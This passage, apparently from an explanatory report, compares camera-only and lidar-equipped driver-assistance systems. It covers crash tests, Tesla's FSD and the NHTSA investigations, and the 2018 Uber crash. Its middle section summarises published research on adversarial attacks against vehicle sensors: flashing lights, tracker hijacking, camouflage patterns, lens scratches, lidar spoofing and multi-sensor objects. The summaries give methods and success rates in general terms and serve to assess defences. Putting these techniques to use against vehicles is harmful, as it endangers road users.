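Several rivals had lidar, which should have helped at night, but one of them, a Leapmotor C10, still drove into the back of the lorry. The crash alone doesn't show whether the car's software missed the lorry or detected it and reacted badly. Many cars in the test swerved before they braked, which is a planning fault rather than a sensor fault.

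Dongchedi's city test put 26 cars through nine scenarios. The Model X again came first, avoiding a collision in eight, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*. The Model 3 failed four, and several cars from other brands ranked above it. In one scenario, child dummies ran into the road. Eleven cars hit them, but neither Tesla did.

These results are evidence that a car can do well in ordinary visibility without lidar. They provide little evidence about bad weather, since Dongchedi held no tests in rain or fog and ran the city test entirely by day. Bridging News reported that Dongchedi stressed the results applied only to the specific scenarios and didn't represent the systems' overall ability.

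Chance also strongly affects the results when each car gets one run per scenario. If two identical cars each have an 80 per cent chance of passing any scenario, there is a 90 per cent chance that their results will differ in at least one of six scenarios. The two Teslas therefore needn't differ from each other to have failed different scenarios. Chance could also help explain why Aito's top model, the M9, failed the lorry scenario that the cheaper M7 passed.

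Repeating a test reduces uncertainty about the car's failure rate, but slowly. A car that passes the same scenario 20 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A single failure is enough to prove that the car can fail in that situation.

### Mark Rober's fog, water and painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober tested a Tesla Model Y in conditions that Dongchedi left out. He used Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, and compared the car with a Lexus fitted with Luminar lidar. Autopilot stopped for a child-sized dummy standing in the road and for one that suddenly moved into the road, but the car hit the dummy in fog and in heavy rain, according to ZME Science. The lidar car detected the dummy every time. Both cars passed a test with bright lights, according to TweakTown's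 *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road*.

The most famous test used a wall painted to look like the road ahead. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025) reports that the lidar-equipped Lexus stopped and the Tesla drove through the wall. Lidar measures the flat surface directly, but a camera-only system has to detect it from how the image changes as the car approaches. On a real road, nearby objects grow faster in the image than distant ones, whereas everything on a painted wall grows at the same rate.

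Viewers raised many objections to the video, which Hawkins reviewed in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird*. Some claimed that Autopilot was off, but raw footage that Rober released later showed it engaged a few seconds before the crash. He switched it on at 42 mph in that footage and at 39 mph in the published video, which suggests more than one take. Luminar supplied the Lexus and promoted the video on its website, although Rober said he had received no payment. Tesla's supporters said he should have used the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD), but Hawkins replied that FSD relies on the same cameras and might have made the same mistake.

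A Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, then repeated the wall test with FSD. His 2022 Model Y, with Tesla's older HW3 computer, failed every run, Carscoops reported. A Cybertruck with the newer HW4 stopped every time. The objection about outdated technology was partly right, since a camera-only car can recognise the wall.

Painted walls are rare on real roads, so the fog and water results matter more. Paul didn't try FSD in rain or with a dummy, so those failures are evidence about Autopilot only. The lidar's success in fog is hard to generalise because it depends on the fog's density and the dummy's distance. The video can show that Autopilot sometimes fails in these conditions, but not how often, because the number of takes is unknown and a company with a stake in the result supplied one of the cars.

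### Pedestrians at night

Insurers and motoring organisations test automatic emergency braking under more controlled conditions. These systems are simpler than FSD because they intervene only when a crash is imminent, but they also need to detect people in the dark. When the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a night-time test in 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half received a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). Carrier Management (2025) reported IIHS research showing that, on real roads, pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but make almost no difference in the dark.

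IIHS later tested how a dummy's clothing affected how well a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru braked for it at 25 mph. Motor1 reported that the Honda and the Mazda hit most of the dummies, slowing for the one in black but driving into the one with reflective strips without slowing. The Subaru stopped in every run but one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips under weak street lighting and the car still cut its speed by more than 80 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). The Subaru performed best of the three and depended most on vision, since its system relies on a pair of forward cameras.

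Extra light didn't always help, and when the dummy wore white, the Mazda slowed less as the road became brighter. IIHS could only speculate about why bright clothing caused problems. A person in reflective strips may look unlike the pedestrians in the images used to train a network.

The American Automobile Association tested four saloon cars from 2024 and 2025 on a closed course. Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy that crossed its path at a right angle, by day and by night (AAA, 2025). At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of runs, up from 0 per cent in a 2019 study with a similar procedure, according to AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection*. Four other models could easily have produced a different figure, but the rise from zero is too large to be luck. High-visibility clothing did no harm by day, when the cars avoided 95 per cent of collisions.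 At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete failure to detect the dummy.

Camera-only cars can pass official tests of this kind. The 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass a new set of driver-assistance tests from NHTSA, including one for pedestrian braking. A pass shows that the car meets a minimum standard but doesn't rank it against cars with other sensors.

### Raw data, clean lenses and lower speeds

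One way to improve a camera's view without adding another kind of sensor is to give the network the camera's raw readings. Cameras normally convert these into an image that looks good to people, which discards some detail in very bright and very dark areas. A 12-bit sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary 8-bit image has 256. A simple conversion merges every 16 raw levels into one, so a faint outline in fog can vanish from the image even though the sensor recorded it.

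Tesla calls its version "direct photon count", and a company representative mentioned it on an earnings call for the first quarter of 2025. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how much the method reduces glare and requested test results. In principle, the method should help when a difference in brightness is small but still present in the raw data. It can't recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove the random variation in a dark scene.

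Wipers and washers can remove water and dirt from the glass, but not fog or dust from the air in front of the car. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can clear, and gives general rain and darkness as examples that wipers and headlights may handle. Tesla's release notes for FSD version 13.2.1, from December 2024, mentioned better camera cleaning.

A car can compensate for a shorter view by slowing down. Suppose it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road. If it can reliably detect a pedestrian 40 metres away, it can stop in time from about 64 km/h. If fog cuts that distance to 20 metres, the safe speed falls to about 43 km/h. But the software can only choose the right speed if it can estimate its current detection distance.

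### Detecting a degraded view

Degradation detection software estimates how much glare, fog, rain or darkness has reduced what a camera can see. An object detector may report no objects either because the road is empty or because fog hides everything on it, so the software has to look for signs of degradation in the image itself. These include large saturated areas, falling contrast, lane markings that disappear at a shorter distance than usual, or a blurred patch that stays in the same place while the scene moves.

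A common approach is to train a classifier on images with and without such problems. The car warns the driver, slows down or hands over control when the classifier's score passes a threshold. As with Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor for missed objects, a threshold that catches nearly every problem may also cause many false alarms. In its letter, NHTSA names two Tesla programs of this type, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and requests their thresholds and counts of correct and false alarms. The agency also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards.

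The warning also has to come early. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres in the second it might take to recognise a dust cloud, and another 90 metres if the driver then needs three seconds to take over. In a supervised car, the driver must also notice the warning. NHTSA says Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and asks for the reasons in the letter. The regulator is examining whether late or missing warnings played a part in nine crashes. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it has to slow down or stop by itself.

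### What FSD V15 changed

Version 14.3.8 of Tesla's driving software, released in August 2026, upgraded the vision encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, to improve its understanding of low-visibility scenes, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026). Version 15 reached its first users in November. Tesla says that this version chooses more appropriate speeds in bad weather and should avoid deep standing water (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). It also has a new vision encoder, which Tesla trained on millions of internet videos.

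Tesla claims that V15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better. Nedelea points out that the company didn't give a baseline figure or specify the driving conditions. Tesla hasn't published enough test data for others to check the claim, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026). Even if the overall figure is right, the improvement in fog or glare could be much larger or much smaller.

V15 also introduced Reality View, which uses AI to generate a realistic picture of the surroundings on the car's screen. 极果's *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？* (2026), a post on a Chinese self-publishing platform, reports that some owners saw it display a clear road in fog too thick for them to see through. The network may extract lane markings and vehicles that a person would miss, but an image generator can also draw a plausible empty road where the cameras have recorded almost nothing. A better test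 would be to place a dummy car in the fog, beyond the driver's view, and check whether it appears on the screen and whether the Tesla brakes for it.

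## Deliberate attacks on cameras and other sensors

An attacker can search for the change to a scene that misleads the software most, whereas glare and fog degrade a camera's view by chance. The usual method starts with a copy of a neural network. A program alters a pattern slightly, checks whether the network's error has grown, and repeats this many times. The finished pattern, which researchers call adversarial, may look like random blotches to a person, yet sharply lower the network's confidence that it has detected the car carrying the pattern. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internal details. A black-box attacker lacks them and often has to design the pattern on a public network and hope that it also works on the self-driving car's network.

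### Emergency lights and flicker

Some attacks need no special pattern. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary flashing emergency lights can make detections flicker. The team, from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, fitted the lights to a car and filmed it through the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including one in a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and five add-on devices sold on Amazon. They then ran four public detectors on the footage.

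In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence in detecting the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, it kept dropping, and for three of the four detectors it fell below 0.4. One detector's confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

The flare from the lamps changes the car's colours in the image with every flash. With one set of lights, the lamps' brightness and the detectors' confidence both rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, which is good evidence that the flashing caused the flicker. The effect depended on the lights. One detector's confidence was at least 0.9 in 90 per cent of frames with blue lights, but below 0.4 in a fifth of frames with red and blue lights. Darkness made the problem worse. In a test at different times of day, the same detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in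 the dark.

The researchers tried adding each of three common trackers, and none helped. But they judged the trackers by the confidence of their output, so some tracks may have persisted between flashes without appearing in that output. At 1.3 flashes a second, a gap of half a cycle lasts less than 0.4 seconds, and many trackers can maintain a track through a gap that short.

The proposed fix, Caracetamol, removes the flare from the image with a neural network, then runs a copy of the detector retrained on night images with added emergency lights. The original detector keeps running on the unaltered image, so that the car loses none of its usual detections. On real videos of emergency vehicles, the average confidence of one detector, YOLOv3, rose from 0.50 to 0.71, and the gap between its highest and lowest scores shrank from 0.69 to 0.23. Another detector improved from 0.63 to 0.81, and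 a third only from 0.49 to 0.56. These scores measure confidence, so they don't show whether the fix also produces more false detections.

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, and they measured detections rather than braking. Tesla replied that its programme for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. NHTSA said it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present".

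An attacker might also disturb the camera's signal directly. *AD²* (2026) found that, in a driving simulator, corrupting only some of the frames made end-to-end systems drive significantly worse. Its attack detector worked well only against attackers who didn't know about it.

### Displacing a track

Trackers protect well against an attack that simply hides an object. If a tracker keeps a record for two seconds after the last detection, an attacker facing a 30-frame-per-second camera has to hide the object in 60 frames in a row, as Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, pointed out. If the attack works in 98 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of 60 successes in a row is

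0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

Tracker hijacking is a much faster attack than simply hiding a car from the detector. It hides the true detection of the car and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false detection to the car's existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the track keeps drifting, and the true detection may be too far away to match it. The attack took two or three altered frames on average, or about a tenth of a second. With three altered frames it nearly always worked, while simple hiding worked at most a quarter of the time.

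The false track can last two seconds, long enough to make a self-driving car brake for a vehicle that seems to be cutting in. The real vehicle is missing for a much shorter time, because the tracker needs only six detections, or 0.2 seconds, to start a new track. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 4 metres in that time. Needless braking is therefore more likely than a collision with the real vehicle, unless the attacker repeats the attack.

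Jia and colleagues altered 20 recorded video clips and used no physical objects. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) later compared that method with their own attack, which succeeded four times as often. The newer attack uses a printed pattern on the back of a car. In outdoor tests with a real car and varying light, it displaced the car's track 77.5 per cent of the time. But the researchers designed it with full knowledge of the detector, and it caused crashes and emergency stops only in a simulator.

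A person can mislead a tracker without altering any frames. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, exploited the assumption that people and vehicles keep moving steadily. By speeding up or slowing down close to someone else, the attacker can make the tracker assign the attacker's record to the other person. The software may then predict the second person's path from the first person's movements. In simulation, the attack always worked against a simple tracker that the researchers knew in full, and up to 93 per cent of the time against others. Simplified versions carried out by people in the real world worked at most 45 per cent of the time.

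In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed pattern on a car's bodywork to make the car appear to move. As a self-driving car approaches, its camera's angle to the pattern changes, and the detector's position error grows. The average error rose from 0.12 to 0.52 metres over three frames, so the camouflaged car seemed to be drifting into the other car's path. In scenes not used to design the pattern, the planning software braked hard 55 to 62 per cent of the time on average, depending on the software. The researchers counted any braking above 3 metres per second squared as hard, a threshold well below emergency braking.

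The attack's highest success rate, 87.5 per cent, came from only eight scenes, the same ones used to design the pattern. All the tests used nuScenes images with the camouflage added by computer. A pattern designed for one detector had little effect on others, shifting a car's detected position by 0.13 metres at most. A carmaker that keeps its network secret therefore has some protection, at least against attacks that need such precise control of an object's detected position.

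### False distances and projected objects

Attacks on distance estimates exploit the visual cues that a network uses in place of direct measurement. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that used printed patterns. A patch on a vehicle caused average errors above 6 metres in real driving video, and a texture covering the whole vehicle caused errors of more than 10 metres. Another group disguised its pattern as a road marking, because depth networks rely heavily on the road surface.

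He et al. altered the camera instead of the scene. A small scratch on the lens or its cover produces a streak when a bright light, such as another car's headlight, shines through it. When these streaks were added to nuScenes images, depth networks placed vehicles up to 32 per cent too close or 36 per cent too far away, so a car 50 metres ahead could appear to be 68 metres away. Tests with a real camera and scratched covers also produced errors far larger than the camera's normal variation.

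The scratch is permanent, but it misleads the network only when a light appears in the right place. The attacker also needs physical access to the victim's car, whereas a pattern beside the road could affect every passing car. Software that looks for suspicious patterns in the scene might miss the scratch, so inspecting the lens is a more direct defence.

Attacks can also fool systems with two cameras. Stereo vision depends on matching the two cameras' images, which a misleading texture can disrupt. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) covered objects with a texture that misled stereo vision networks. One version of the attack blended the object into its surroundings.

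Attackers can project a pattern onto an object instead of printing it. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used projected light to make parts of objects disappear from a network's depth estimate. They refined the patterns on real objects, which avoids the usual mismatch between a computer image and its physical copy, but they tested the attack on a depth network rather than a driving car.

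A projector can also show a recognisable picture, such as a pedestrian on the road, that a detector may mistake for a real one. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues studied these "phantom" attacks on driver-assistance systems in 2020, and Feldman and colleagues list projections among the methods that have triggered unwanted reactions in real systems. Lidar would measure the flat road or wall behind the picture, as it did with Mark Rober's painted wall. Camera software could check whether the figure's size, lighting and movement fit the scene. Daylight is also a partial defence because it washes out projected images, as Wang and colleagues point out about an earlier projector attack on trackers that worked in dark surroundings.

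### Hidden signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial car. The broadest test on production cars, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), tried published methods for hiding stop and speed-limit signs against four car models from leading brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

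One reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If the car has 20 independent chances and the attack has a 90 per cent chance of working each time, it has only a 12 per cent chance of hiding the sign throughout. The same memory helps an attacker trying to make the car detect a fake sign. A fake with a 10 per cent chance of fooling the detector in each frame has an 88 per cent chance of fooling it at least once in 20 independent frames.

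Some attacks worked every time on a particular car and sign, so some models are vulnerable despite the low average. Still, the results show that testing a network on its own can greatly overstate the danger to a complete system. This may not hold for pedestrians and vehicles, because they move and a car can't simply remember them at a fixed place.

### False and missing lidar points

An attacker can shine light at a lidar to create a false object in its point cloud or remove a real one. Earlier demonstrations used stationary or slow vehicles. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of light. It hid objects from a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h in 83.5 per cent of attempts, but only from within 4 metres.

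In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h on a private road. As the car approached a pedestrian standing beside the lane, from 70 metres away to 20, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of measurements. The approach took three seconds. Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

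Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false objects much harder to create, and some code the pulses so that the lidar can recognise its own echoes. The researchers developed a second attack against coded pulses, with less convincing results. The table compares that attack's success at 60 km/h with how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Attack success | Missed without an attack |
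|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 72% | 50% |

At 20 to 30 metres, the attack apparently made no difference. The detector already missed the pedestrian about half the time.

The 60 km/h car only carried the lidar and didn't react to its data. To test how a vehicle would react, Sato and colleagues used a small self-driving test vehicle. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it hit the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle brake from 15 km/h to a stop and stay stopped for as long as the attack continued. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports a similar result with mirrors, which created a phantom obstacle that made the driving software stop.

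According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, hiding an object from lidar causes a crash only if the attack is uninterrupted, the object is close, and the system prioritizes lidar over its other sensors. A car whose cameras still detect the object could therefore stop.

Defences are still at the research stage. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a method for recovering the real scene from the full recorded waveform, because an ordinary point cloud under attack is almost pure noise. *ATLAS* (2026) provides more than 460,000 lidar scans with simulated attacks for testing such methods. Simulation allows researchers to compare defences on equal terms, but a defence that works in simulation still needs to be tested against real interference.

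### Radar and attacks on several sensors

Attackers can also jam a radar with noise or send it false echoes. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a system that faked an object's distance and speed at the same time, and a study that used false echoes to provoke emergency braking and lane changes.

Radar attacks may do little damage when a system also has cameras. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that removing 70 per cent of the radar points made depth estimates only slightly less accurate. Adding false radar targets hardly changed the position and size of detected objects, probably because these networks rely mainly on their cameras. If so, they would be as exposed to camera attacks as a camera-only system, and radar would help them less in fog than its physics would lead one to expect.

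Using several sensors makes an attack harder, because a false object in the lidar data normally doesn't appear in the camera image. But a physical object can affect several sensors at once. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Cao and colleagues carried out the first such attack in 2021, using 3D-printed objects that went undetected by every camera-lidar fusion detector tested. In 2024, Li and colleagues designed a single object to mislead camera, lidar and radar together. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) uses generative AI to design objects that fool both camera-only and camera-lidar detectors. It needs only the detectors' confidence scores, so keeping a network's internal details secret gives less protection against it.

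*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) takes the opposite approach, making the camera and lidar data agree on an object that doesn't exist. The researchers fed false sensor outputs directly to the fusion software instead of physically fooling the sensors. The experiment shows a weakness in the software, but doesn't test whether an attacker could keep two false signals aligned on a moving car.

### Attack success and crash risk

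An attack success rate is the chance of an error once an attacker has chosen the place, prepared the attack and aimed it at a car. The risk on an ordinary journey also depends on how often such attacks happen, which none of these experiments measured, and how often the errors lead to crashes. A 96 per cent success rate against lidar and a 77.5 per cent rate against cameras don't show that lidar is less safe, because the attacks involved different equipment, objects and amounts of attacker knowledge.

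Drivers encounter emergency lights even when no one is attacking the car, so *PaniCar* identifies a plausible cause of ordinary crashes. Estimating the risk would require testing the production software and counting how often cars pass such lights safely.

Researchers staged the attacks described here, so they aren't evidence that anyone has used one maliciously on a public road. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their lidar attack that way, though they note that robotaxi companies may have their own defences. They warned several companies before publishing. A real attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because a scratched lens looks like wear and a false lidar object may leave only a record of the car braking on an empty road.

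## What crash and defect investigations found

The largest investigation of a camera-only system began on 17 October 2024, when NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in poor visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall.

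### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure of FSD's degradation detection software to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The definition doesn't include the absence of radar, so Tesla could in principle satisfy the agency with software that recognises glare sooner and warns the driver in time, without adding another sensor.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In a later letter, the agency added that the drivers may not have known that conditions had become too poor for FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

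NHTSA wrote in its summary that in "each of these crashes", FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". "These" most naturally refers to the "additional crashes" in the previous sentence, which the agency found in Tesla's responses, rather than to all nine crashes. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there were, or whether they are among the nine. It attributes two of the nine to Tesla and seven to mandatory crash reports or the media, so the additional crashes could be as few as two. The fatal crash also supports the narrower reading. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* mentions a pedestrian killed by a Tesla on FSD, and losing track of a vehicle ahead would not obviously explain such a death.

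NHTSA's description of the FSD crashes combines two failures, losing a car that the system had detected and never detecting it, and doesn't give the frequency of each. In glare or fog, flicker is a more likely reason for losing a car than occlusion. The agency has published no distance estimates or confidence scores from the crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether misjudged distance contributed.

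Tesla has changed the warning software since the fatal crash on 28 November 2023. The company filed its report of that crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The dates suggest that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA doesn't say so. Tesla later told the agency that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three or had any effect on the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

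The true number of crashes is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

### The "Radar Saves Us" document

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests for information. The fourth concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA wrote that the document appears relevant to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception in the conditions of the nine crashes. The agency asked for the emails and meeting notes about the document, the test records and data behind it, and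 an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

The document isn't public. Electrek argues that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title and NHTSA's interest. The document could equally describe a few incidents in which radar helped, or make a proposal that other engineers rejected. Any test results in it could be unusually valuable, because Tesla has sold cars with and without radar and could have compared them on the same roads.

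Answers to several other requests would help outsiders even if the document turned out to be minor. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it estimates relative speed in each. It asked how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, and how long drivers then have before the system disengages. It also asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla's 2021 switch to cameras alone. Tesla's answers could show how far the published results for research networks apply to its own cars.

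NHTSA is also examining what Tesla told drivers to expect. It quoted 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked Tesla whether each one was accurate. The statements are relevant to the defect because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch for fog and depends more on the car's warning.

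Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The company asked for more time on 5 August, and the next day the agency extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include those about "Radar Saves Us", the glare-reducing photon-count method, the individual crashes and the tests from before and after 2021. The August deadline still applied to the answers about detection distances and mileage. The memo appears to be the latest public document in the investigation, so neither Tesla's answers nor NHTSA's conclusions seem to be available as of early December 2026.

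### Phantom braking after the removal of radar

NHTSA opened an earlier investigation, into phantom braking, on 16 February 2022. The agency had received 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The number had reached 758 by early May, when the agency sent Tesla its first list of questions (NHTSA, 2022). The closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla. Without duplicates, these describe about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars.

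Drivers typically reported that their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, a little under half that of an emergency stop. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

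The timing gives some support to the idea that removing radar made phantom braking worse. Tesla began delivering these models without radar in May 2021, and the first 354 complaints came in the nine months before February 2022. NHTSA also found that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. The agency doesn't describe this behaviour or say how strong the pattern was.

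But other things changed at about the same time. NHTSA dates the rise in complaints to November 2021, about six months after the first cars without radar, and says it also coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Owners who read that the government is collecting reports of phantom braking are more likely to file one. Tesla was also updating its software throughout this period. A better test would compare how often cars with and without radar braked needlessly per mile on the same roads, but NHTSA published no such comparison.

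Reported incidents of unexpected braking fell after Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, which suggests that software was at least part of the cause. NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had not put radar back into these cars, so if the decline reflects better driving, the company achieved it with cameras alone. Some owners may instead have become used to the problem or stopped reporting it. Recordings from the cars would be better evidence than complaints, and Tesla has some. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked for the speed and deceleration in 148 clips, all from one Tesla investigation, that had been classed as false-positive slowdowns. The closing summary gives no separate results for those clips.

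On 29 June 2026, NHTSA closed its 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla vehicles without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. Reuters reported the closure on 2 July in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported that two occupied Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged when the fatal crashes happened. The cars may have stopped because of phantom braking, a fault in the car or a driver who failed to respond to warnings. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so these crashes can't yet count as evidence of a perception failure.

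### Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018

Two well-documented crashes show that similar failures can also occur in cars with lidar and radar. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat.

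The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in its report HAR-19/03. The table shows how the system classified the woman and how it predicted she would move.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
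| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, the typical goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's past positions. An unknown object had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary.

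The system measured the woman's positions but discarded them each time it changed her classification, so it could not use them to predict that she was crossing the road. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person moves about 4 metres in three seconds, which is easy to see in lidar data. The system could have predicted a crossing away from a crosswalk if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

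The system had enough time to stop the car. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, stopping from 44 mph takes about 42 metres, and the car was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. The radar had first detected the woman more than three seconds before the car reached that point. If the software had kept her past positions and used them to predict that she would enter the car's lane, the car could probably have stopped with ordinary automatic braking.

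A second design choice delayed braking further. When the software recognised an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 22 metres from the woman. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have avoided the collision, or at least made it much less severe.

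When the second was up, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to use one operator in each car instead of two.

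Lidar and radar helped in this crash, since radar detected the woman in the dark from more than 100 metres away. A camera-only system might have detected her later, although the NTSB's timeline doesn't show when the cameras alone could have done so. The error happened in the software that used the sensors' measurements, so the extra sensors did not prevent it. A camera-only system that discards past positions in the same way would make the same mistake, and its position estimates would be less accurate.

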